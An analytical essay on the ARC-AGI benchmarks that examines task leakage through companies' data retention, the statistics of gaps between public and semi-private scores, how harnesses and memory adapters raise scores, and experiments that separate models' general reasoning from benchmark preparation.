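A test can expose tasks even if it produces no score. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting failed to finish ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set because the interface kept timing out, according to ARC Prize posts copied in szatkus1's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's servers had presumably received many of the tasks by then.

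The Foundation can remove the results of a company that targets its hidden tasks and ban the company from future tests, permanently if necessary. But it has to detect the targeting first, and the policy doesn't give the academic panel that ARC Prize appointed access to a company's logs. The panel reviews the Foundation's own methods and data security.

### What a leaked task is worth

A leaked request contains no official answer, but a company could easily produce one. People average about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 task, so all 120 semi-private tasks would take one person about ten hours. One person probably couldn't solve them all, since eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives the human panel's average as 60%, but a small group could solve nearly all of them in a few days.

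An accidental leak would probably help less. If a company's data collection picked up old requests along with the model's replies, some of those replies would be wrong, and training on them would teach the next model to repeat the mistakes. But the demonstrations in the requests would still be correct examples of each hidden rule, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned its rules from demonstrations alone.

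For ARC-AGI-3, the company receives pictures of a game rather than its code. A log of a long run would still record how the game responded to hundreds of moves, which might be enough to rebuild the game.

### The refusal to test Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the Foundation chose not to score Claude Fable 5, a leading model, because it could not get zero data retention. Anthropic had just released the model, which it calls "Mythos-class", under new terms. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from 9 June the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered models of this class, and could keep them longer for a safety investigation or if the law required it. The purpose was to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic considered this impossible to do well without stored data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention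 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic promised not to train on the stored prompts and to log any staff access to them, as quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. The Foundation still declined to run its verified tests. The Foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

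The Foundation had reasons to refuse, even though a copy that Anthropic deletes after 30 days and never trains on would do no harm. It uses the same tasks for every company and can't make a leaked task secret again. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it harder to insist on zero retention from other companies.

The terms covered only Anthropic's most capable models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Foundation tested Claude Opus 5 on all three versions in July, so the terms apparently did not cover it.

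Anthropic changed its terms in September, when it launched Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that eligible customers could use the new model with zero data retention for the time being, and that a new system would later store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. If the Foundation used that system, it would control any remaining copy of its tasks.

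In ARC Prize's results table, Fable 5.1 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In November, Fable 5.2 became the first Fable model in the table with a score on ARC-AGI-3, at 97.72%.

The record for the original Fable 5 is less clear. The table now lists it at 98.5% and 89.2% on the two grid versions, dated 9 June, but doesn't show when or under what terms the Foundation ran it. In early September, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the model had no published result on ARC-AGI-3. Yet The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* had already attributed a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models to ARC Prize. That figure might come from the public games, which the Foundation could run without exposing any semi-private tasks.

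The Foundation kept to its rule despite the drawbacks, but it had little influence over the outcome. Anthropic reversed its policy after talking to more than 100 business customers, many of them in regulated industries such as finance and health care. The Foundation is a nonprofit with a few hundred puzzles to protect, and it benefits from zero data retention mainly because banks and hospitals want it too.

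### The gap between public and semi-private scores

Since the Foundation can't inspect a company's servers, it checks the scores for signs of a leak. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so overfitting should raise the public score more than the semi-private one and leave a gap between them. If the semi-private tasks then leak, the semi-private score should rise too. The Foundation therefore treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign of a leak.

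When the Foundation verifies an outside submission, it treats a much higher score on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones as a warning sign. This check can't detect a leak of the semi-private tasks, which would help a bad submission pass. Suppose a system that can solve 60% of new tasks has trained on the public answers and scores 90% on those tasks. The 30-point gap between its public and semi-private scores would reveal the problem. If it had also trained on leaked semi-private tasks, it might score 90% on both sets and pass the check.

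A wide gap between public and semi-private scores is also ambiguous. Poetiq observed in 2025 that many language models did much worse on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks than on its public ones, and The Decoder attributed the gap to public tasks in the training data. But the Foundation says ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are also easier, which would produce a gap without any overfitting.

### How large a gap luck can produce

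Luck also produces gaps. If a system solves each task with probability p, independently of the others, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{public}}} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{semi-private}}}}$$

With p at 50% and 120 tasks in each ARC-AGI-2 set, this is √(0.25/120 + 0.25/120), or about 6.5 percentage points. The same calculation for all three versions, assuming equally hard sets, shows how often an honest system would fall outside the accepted range:

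| Version | Public and semi-private tasks | Accepted gap | Standard error at 50% skill | Honest systems outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 and 100 | 10 points | 5.6 points | 7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 and 120 | 3 points | 6.5 points | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 and 55 | 15 points | At most 12.1 points | At most about 21% |

(The ARC-AGI-3 figures are upper limits because a game can earn partial credit, which makes scores vary less than if every game were simply won or lost.)

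The 64% is probably too high, because the Foundation matched the difficulty of the two ARC-AGI-2 sets instead of drawing both at random. If both sets contain the same number of tasks that a system always solves and the same number that it never solves, only the remaining tasks can contribute to the gap between its scores. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of solving each task in a third of each set, always solves another third, and never solves the last third. The standard error then falls to 3.7 points, and an honest system misses the range about 42% of the time. If only a tenth of the tasks are uncertain and the rest are still split evenly, it misses about 14% of the time.

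It is unclear how closely real task sets match this ideal. The Foundation calibrated the difficulty of its tasks on people, and BARC's results showed that the same tasks aren't always hard for models.

Claude Opus 5 shows how easily a result can move across the 3-point line. ARC Prize's task-by-task results have it missing 11 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at its High setting and 6 at Max, which gives public scores of 90.8% and 95.0%. Its semi-private scores were 88.3% and 90.4%. The gap is therefore 2.5 points at one setting and 4.6 at the other, for the same model. (The limit applies to outside submissions, so this had no consequences for Anthropic.)

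Luck can also hide a real leak. If 12 of the 120 semi-private tasks leaked and a model that would normally solve half of them solved all 12, its score would rise by about 5 percentage points. That is about one standard error if the tasks are treated as independent.

Tracking the gap across many models is more informative than measuring it for one. The two sets stay the same, so if one is harder, it should be harder for most models. A change in the gap must therefore have another cause, which could be a leak or something else.

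### Why the gap can narrow or stay still

On ARC-AGI-1, the gap between public and semi-private scores has already narrowed. In December 2024, ARC Prize described the semi-private tasks as a way "to assess overfitting". That month, o3-preview scored 75.7% on them, 7.1 points below its public score. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at its Max setting missed 5 of the 400 public tasks and scored 97.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of about 1.3 points.

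This would count as a warning under the Foundation's rule, but the high scores explain it just as well, because a model that scores 97.5% on the semi-private tasks can't score more than 2.5 points higher on the public ones. Comparing error rates avoids this problem. o3-preview failed 1.4 times as often on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones, and Opus 5 failed twice as often. By that measure the gap has widened, but so few errors remain that one or two tasks would change the ratio considerably.

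Ten of the 38 entries in ARC Prize's results table score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none scores higher. The ten include models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which suggests that they all fail on the same task or two, perhaps because the official answer is debatable. If the official answers had leaked, some model would probably have exceeded 98.5%. But companies receive the tasks without those answers, so the shared limit doesn't rule out a leak of the tasks themselves.

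Better general ability can also close the gap between public and semi-private scores without leakage, because a model that can work out new rules gains less from having seen the public tasks.

Practice on generated lookalikes, by contrast, can raise public and semi-private scores together, so the gap between them doesn't reveal it. If a model goes from 60% to 80% on the public tasks and from 55% to 75% on the semi-private ones, the gap stays at 5 points. The Foundation believes that this kind of practice has already affected commercial models.

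### Which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder

The Foundation has contradicted itself on whether ARC-AGI-3 scores should be higher on the public or the semi-private games. According to the April 2026 paper, the public games are intentionally easier for both people and AI, and the private ones are "significantly more difficult". In its June posts, the Foundation used this to explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. But by November 2026, the Foundation described the public games as harder in its testing policy and predicted higher scores on the semi-private set.

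The Foundation doesn't explain the change in the policy. The early scores support the paper, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the public games, scoring 13.3% in OpenAI's own test with the official software against a verified 7.8%. One possible explanation is that both models were too weak to get far. They earned much of their credit on early levels, which may be easier in the public games. A stronger model's score depends more on the late levels, so the Foundation may have seen the order reverse as models improved. The policy may also contain a mistake.

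The answer determines how a leak would affect the scores. Suppose a model that hasn't benefited from a leak scores 40% on the public games and 50% on the semi-private ones, as expected under the policy. A leak that raises the semi-private score to 60% would widen the gap from 10 points to 20. Someone watching for a narrowing gap would miss the leak, although a submission with a 20-point gap would fail the 15-point check.

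### Looking for a leak with the private set

Nobody appears to have published evidence that any semi-private task has leaked. The Foundation calls leakage a possibility, but its best evidence of overfitting is Gemini 3's use of ARC's colours, which the model could have learned from the public tasks alone. Outsiders can't easily check for a leak because ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the 25 public games and a single total for the hidden ones, as noted in a catalogue entry on *ARC-AGI-3* from Stanford's AIMS lab.

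The Foundation could make a better comparison, between a model's scores on the semi-private and private sets. Chollet and colleagues describe the private set as "theoretically free from leakage", and in ARC-AGI-2 the two sets are the same size. If semi-private tasks had leaked into a model's training, the model should do better on them than on the private ones.

Sending the private tasks to a company would expose them too, so this works only for models that the Foundation can download and run on its own computers. DeepSeek, which releases models for download, has four entries in ARC Prize's table between July and October 2026. If its servers had kept tasks from the earlier tests, its later models might show the effect. Competition entries already run on both sets, but their developers tune them to the semi-private scores, which would produce the same pattern even without a leak.

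The private set might also be harder. To check, the Foundation could run a solver on both that can't have seen either set, such as CompressARC, which starts from random weights for every puzzle. If CompressARC did equally well on both sets while a language model did much better on the semi-private one, a leak would be a more plausible explanation. But CompressARC solves so few ARC-AGI-2 tasks that its scores would give only a rough idea of how hard each set is.

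For commercial models that can't be downloaded, the Foundation could send each company a random half of the semi-private tasks, then test the company's next model on the full set. Because the half was chosen at random, a clearly higher score on those tasks than on the rest would be strong evidence of a leak. But with only 60 tasks in each half, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a model that solves half the tasks, so a single test would detect only a large leak.

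## Harnesses and settings built for the benchmark

The harness can raise a score even if no task leaks and nobody changes the model. Every test needs this software to show the model each task and pass on its answer. It can also check the model's answers, prompt the model to correct them, or store its notes from one move to the next.

### Poetiq: the same model at 38 times the price

In late 2025, the Foundation opened a leaderboard category for software built around commercial models. Chollet and colleagues report that the Foundation verified Poetiq's program-writing harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks by itself, at $0.81 per task, and 54% with Poetiq's harness, at $31 per task.

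Chollet and colleagues call this kind of method a refinement loop. The model proposes a solution, the harness tests it and reports the result, and the model tries again. ARC's grid puzzles suit such loops because the harness can reject any program that fails on a demonstration.

Some of the 23-point gain may come from spending 38 times as much on each task. One could test this by spending $31 per task on Gemini 3 Pro without the harness, for example by asking for many answers and submitting the most common one. If that also solved about half the tasks, the loop itself would account for little of the gain.

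Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. The gain therefore wasn't specific to Gemini, though it could still be specific to ARC. In January 2026, the Foundation said that all the refinement harnesses it had observed were domain-specific. It also mentioned two toolkits, GEPA and DSPy, that could support similar refinement loops for any task with a feedback signal.

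### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3's games have no demonstrations to check a program against, and the score depends on how few actions a system needs. The Foundation calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out the calculation as follows:

1. For each level that the system completes, divide the human number of actions by the system's number. The human number comes from the middle performer among the testers who finished that level, which means the third best of four or five.
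2. If the result is above 1.15, reduce it to 1.15.
3. Square it. This is the level's score, and a level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.
4. Average the levels of a game, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on.
5. If the average exceeds the weighted share of levels completed, reduce it to that share.
6. Average the games.

With h for the human actions on a level, a for the system's actions, and n levels of which the system completes the first k, steps 1 to 5 are

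$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2 \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a person needs 10 actions for a level and a system needs 20. The ratio is 0.5, and its square gives a score of 25%. If this is level 3 of a five-level game, it has 3/15 of the weight and adds 5 points to the game's score. (The paper's examples have five levels, although its design rules require at least six.)

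Squaring the ratio penalizes brute force, because a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% instead of 10%. The cap in step 2 limits the effect of accidental exploits. Without it, a system that found a two-action trick for a level that takes people 20 actions would have a ratio of 10, and that level would count as much as 100 levels played at human speed. The weights reduce the effect of luck, since a program that presses keys at random sometimes wins the easy first level.

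Step 5 stops a system from making up for unfinished levels with speed on the others. A system that completes four of five levels at the maximum ratio has a weighted average of 88% but scores 67% for the game.

The paper contradicts itself on the highest possible score for a level. The text gives the maximum as 115%, but the formula squares 1.15, which makes it 132%. Suppose a system completes all five levels of a game, earns the maximum on the first four and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on the last. Its score would be 96.5% by the formula, 85% by the text and 75% if level scores were capped at 100%. A score close to 100% therefore doesn't prove that a system matched people on every level.

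The rule also doesn't limit reasoning or tool calls, because only moves in the game count as actions. A harness can let a model rebuild the game in code, try thousands of plans in that copy, and play only the shortest. Planning before acting is part of what the games test, but a harness that supplies the planning method gives the model some of the harness builders' knowledge.

The Foundation saves money by stopping a system once it has used five times as many actions as humans on a level. The Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on level 2 of 5 also cannot attempt the last three levels, which carry 80% of the weight.

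### What the April rescoring changed

The Foundation changed the scoring rule within a month of launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second best of ten players as the human baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. The April revision compared models with a more typical player and gave a small bonus for beating that player.

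| Model | Score in March 2026 | Score in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 doubled its score and moved from third place to first. GPT 5.4's score fell. Neither change can explain that drop, because both make the rule more generous. The Foundation may have run the model again or changed something else. All four models stayed below 1%, so they were still far behind people, but their ranking changed too easily to mean much.

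Even the new baseline is demanding, because it excludes everyone who failed to finish a level. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The Foundation wants to keep both task-specific and domain-specific overfitting off its official leaderboard, and it applies both terms to harnesses as well as training. Adjusting a harness after playing the public games, then reporting a score on those games, is task-specific overfitting. To show how much this can inflate scores, the Foundation released a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. The Foundation cannot find out who has looked at the public games, so it excludes all scores on them from the official leaderboard.

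A harness overfits to the domain if it contains strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, which may work even on games its author has never seen.

The Foundation hired researchers to test how well such harnesses work on games they weren't built for. The researchers built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, before they had access to the rest, and the Foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

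The 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so the test's format didn't hold it back. The Foundation also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but this pair of games is weak evidence for that. TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper names, so the harness may have succeeded on a game that was new to its builders, although The Decoder describes it as a known game and the researchers may have seen the variant elsewhere. BP35 may have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness. Average scores for the three practice games and for all the others would be much more informative.

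### From no harness to two

In spring 2026, the Foundation decided to use no harness for official scores, reasoning that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. In practice, it used minimal software that was the same for every model. The software gave the model a short instruction to win the game and carried each of its replies over to the next turn, so the model could write notes to itself. Developers could post results from their own harnesses on the Community Leaderboard, but the Foundation warned readers not to treat these results as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

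The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had a verified score of 7.8% and The Decoder reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI examined its model's games and found that, after every move, the official software discarded the private reasoning the model had produced before replying. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

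OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI published no score for either setting alone, so it is unclear which one helped more. The result does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Opus 5, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the hidden games and without these settings.

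Chollet accepted much of the criticism. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as the Foundation reports the settings and costs clearly.

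By September, the ARC Prize Foundation was reporting results under two harnesses. According to its testing policy, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its choice, much like the spring setup. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing memory, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

The first model with published results under both conditions was GPT-6 Astra, whose scores and total costs on the semi-private games ARC Prize lists by reasoning effort:

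| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, and at the same level the gap is as large as 60 points. More reasoning per move helped a lot under the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that loses its earlier reasoning can partly make up for it by thinking harder at each move. The adapter also made every run cheaper, so greater spending can't explain its gain, though it might explain part of Poetiq's.

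### The December figures

Faisal reports scores for newer models, taken from the Foundation's announcement of 4 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% under the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%. The Foundation's results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter.

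Faisal's article is the only source here for most of these commercial scores. It overlaps with the winning team's press release on Fields Model's results in the two contests, and the reported results match.

If the 97.72% is an adapter score, which model leads depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 is almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness but about 2 points behind it with an adapter. Gemini 4 Argon gains nearly 48 points from its adapter, while Fable 5.2 would gain less than 17. With adapters, all three score between 97.5% and 100%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

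### Is a model's own memory outside help?

One argument for counting adapter scores is that people who took the same test remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, while the Standard harness removes most of a model's reasoning after each move. The Foundation says it tries to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure. The removed reasoning is part of how the model learns from the game. Restoring it gives the model no prior knowledge of ARC, so there is no reason under Chollet's formula to count it as preparation.

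OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and sells them that way. A test without retained reasoning measures the model in a setup that few customers would choose. The Foundation had also predicted that useful harness ideas would move into commercial products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique used by outside researchers and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If a general feature is now part of the product, excluding it means testing an older kind of system.

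The case against adapters is that they make models hard to compare. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra's weights were the same in both conditions and only the software differed. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented 99.9% as the model's score and claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". If every company designs its own adapter, a difference between two models' scores may come from their memory software.

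But The Next Web's title goes too far, because the settings alone can't account for Astra's result. GPT-5.6 Sol also used retained reasoning and compaction, and it scored only 38.3% on the public games. Astra's Standard score does show that it needed the settings to reach its result.

Outsiders can't fully inspect an adapter, which is a more serious problem. The Foundation can't read the retained reasoning, and a summary can contain more than a neutral record of what happened. For example, a company could instruct its compaction software to list what each key does and what might count as winning. Those instructions would help with almost any ARC-AGI-3 game, and they would be a hand-written strategy inside a feature that looks general. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but outsiders largely have to take a company's word that it meets Chollet's condition that nobody developed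 the settings for the benchmark.

Companies also have more reason to investigate a bad score than a good one. OpenAI studied the official software because GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and it found a real flaw. A company whose model came first would have little reason to look for settings that had helped it, so corrections will tend to raise scores even if each one is justified.

An adapter score is a better estimate than a Standard score of what a customer's system can do, and probably also of how well the complete system learns within a game. The Standard condition uses the same software for every model, but it puts models that rely heavily on retained reasoning at a disadvantage. If one model scores 30 points higher than another in the Standard condition, the first model may be better at learning games, or only better at writing notes.

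### The open harnesses of 2026

The Foundation's yearly competition provides harnesses that anyone can inspect. In the summer, ARC Prize honoured three entries for ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won first place with "The Duck", a harness that uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The Duck stores the game state in Python variables and lets the model write and run code between moves. The model can view the board as a picture or as text and zoom in on parts of it.

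When a conversation gets too long, The Duck drops the oldest messages, the practice that OpenAI criticised. This may do less harm here because the Python session stays open, so the model can store what it has learned in variables that remain after the messages are dropped.

Reki, the second-place entry, contains more direct advice about games. It shows pictures of the board to another open model, Gemma-4-31B, which revises a written memory about every ten steps. When Reki needs an exploratory click, fixed rules favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Another rule stops it from clicking on a type of object that has never responded. Someone who had played several ARC-AGI-3 games could easily come up with these rules, and they would be of little use for writing an essay or fixing a program.

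Under Chollet's distinction, neither entry qualifies for the official leaderboard, because their builders made them for the benchmark and fitted them to its format. The entries differ in how much information about the games they give the model. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its results worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and the use of pictures. If that is right, most of The Duck could work in other domains, unlike Reki's clicking rules. Reki's builders made each trick easy to switch off, so anyone can measure how much it contributes.

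Together, the Duke and Tufa Labs results show that a hand-written strategy can raise a model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game it fits, yet still hurt performance on average across games that nobody on the team has seen.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal, though not necessarily with the summer version of The Duck. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that Fields Model finished 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of NVIDIA's team, so Fields Model scored about 71.2% and NVIDIA's team about 59.3%. These entries ran offline on the private games, and the top two scored slightly more than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached on the semi-private games under the Standard harness. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it suggests that software written for ARC can close much of the gap between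 an open model and a leading commercial one.

The contest's best paper may offer a way to give every model a memory without relying on each company's adapter. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors keep a complete record of what the model saw and did, and let the model search it with code. The Foundation could run all models with one open version of this software and inspect everything it stores. Companies would probably still withhold their models' private reasoning, so the record would include the moves and notes but not all the reasoning behind them. A model's score under those conditions would at least show how much of the adapter's gain comes from remembering the game and how much from keeping the hidden reasoning.

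## Separating general ability from preparation

The Foundation can run the same model with different harnesses, but nobody outside a laboratory can remove part of its training. Researchers therefore have to look for indirect signs of preparation, mostly by changing the test and measuring how far the score falls.

### One model on two versions

A model that owes its ARC-AGI-1 score to preparation should do much worse on a version released too late for it to train on. On this reasoning, o3 looks heavily prepared. ARC Prize reported that the public model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which had been released only a month earlier. The gap is even wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 0.4% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

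However, ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, who need about 300 seconds per task instead of about 30. If each ARC-AGI-2 task were like solving ten ARC-AGI-1 tasks without a mistake, a system that solves 53% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks would solve only 0.53¹⁰, or 0.2%, of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, even if it had never practised. Real tasks aren't built this way, but the calculation shows that extra difficulty alone could explain a drop like o3's.

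CompressARC is a rough control for preparation because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Its score still fell from 20% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks to 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Training on earlier puzzles can't explain that drop, although CompressARC's designers used ARC-AGI-1 tasks while developing it.

People take longer on the harder version, but the average person solves about 60% of the tasks in either one. So o3 had a weakness that people don't share, though it may have been difficulty with long chains of reasoning rather than a dependence on practice.

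*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* treats the comparison between versions as the critical test of genuine reasoning, and reports that every kind of method scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The best models no longer drop that much. In the survey's own figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of about a quarter. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The narrowing of the gap is no easier to interpret than the gap itself, because developers had ARC-AGI-2's public tasks throughout that time.

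Comparisons with ARC-AGI-3 are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, but ARC-AGI-3 uses games, which differ from the grid puzzles in format and scoring, and the official software discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

### The same puzzles in other symbols

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, changed only how the puzzles look to the model. The group, which includes Melanie Mitchell, replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each form of the public evaluation tasks:

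| Tasks | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

When symbols replaced the usual digits, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1, far more than chance is likely to produce with 400 tasks. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell by about 8 points, a third of its original score. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC tasks has overfitted the model to the digits. Gemini 3's unprompted use of ARC's colours makes this more plausible.

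But a model that had never seen ARC might also do better with digits, because tables and computer code are full of them, while grids of question marks and ampersands are rare. The software that splits text into units for the model may also merge neighbouring symbols, which would make columns harder to line up. Repeating the preliminary experiment on newly written puzzles would help test this. If symbols lower the score just as much on those puzzles, practice on ARC isn't the cause.

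The test also doesn't detect most of what a model could learn from practice. A model that has learned hundreds of rules from generated puzzles can still use them after someone swaps the symbols. The effect of preparation could therefore be larger than 14 points.

Showing the puzzles as pictures had a much larger effect. Beger and colleagues tested this on ConceptARC, whose puzzles are simpler than ARC's and grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". At medium effort, o3 solved 77.1% of them as text but only 5.6% as pictures, which rose to 29.2% when it could run Python code. People, who also worked from pictures, solved 73%.

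Much of that collapse seems to come from poor vision. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40% of the picture puzzles but answered fewer of them correctly. A low score on an altered test can therefore understate a model's reasoning ability.

### Newly written puzzles

For *PotARCin*, members of the same group wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, with rules of their own. They gave these to five models, along with ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks:

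| Model | Public training tasks | New puzzles | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45% | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17% | 46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24% | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31% | 53 |

Models that relied on practice would show drops like these, but the new puzzles may simply be harder. The group estimates that they are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. It kept a puzzle if at least one member other than the puzzle's author could solve it, and never measured how often ordinary people succeed.

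Comparing the models with each other partly avoids this problem, because they were all given the same puzzles. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on the public tasks, but Gemini's score fell 20 points more than Opus's on the new ones. Practice on public material might explain the difference, but Anthropic reportedly trained Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks too, and Opus used about twice as much reasoning on the new puzzles as Gemini or GPT-5.4. A real difference in ability may also not show on an easy test, since two models that both score close to 90% have little room to differ.

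Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created a much larger set of new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using a generator they built for ConceptARC-style tasks. The generator combines a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action on them, such as recolouring everything inside a rectangle. They reviewed 1,600 of its tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the test grids correctly.

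Each task had ten test grids, and even the best model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of tasks. If Qwen's success depended only on whether it had found the rule, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of tasks, compared with about 1% if its success on each grid were independent of the others. The real figure lies between these, so the model seems to understand some rules well and others only partly. Copying errors could also explain many of the failures, since a solver that knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right in only 35% of tasks.

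Scores on counting tasks can depend heavily on which puzzles are used. On the original ConceptARC, public since 2023, o3 solved 80% of the counting tasks and people solved 61%. On the new counting tasks, no model scored above 33%. Familiarity with the original tasks may explain the difference, but Mondorf and colleagues didn't test o3 on the new ones, and the original answers were often tiny grids that are easy to write.

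There is also evidence that the models learn something more general than individual puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of tasks with the same operation, such as moving or removing objects, are close together even when the tasks' rules differ. Memorizing solved puzzles would not require this grouping, but the models may have learned it from practice on many ARC-style puzzles.

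### Correct grids from unintended rules

A solver can produce a correct grid even if it misunderstood the puzzle, so Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule along with each answer to a ConceptARC puzzle. The researchers then judged by hand whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the solver must return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent colour codes in order and take the second, which happened to give the right answer. In another, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour code, and removed the first two on the list. That rule fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test grid.

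About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about the same share of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. The figure for people was 7%, or 9% after excluding the roughly 19% of their correct answers whose rules nobody could classify.

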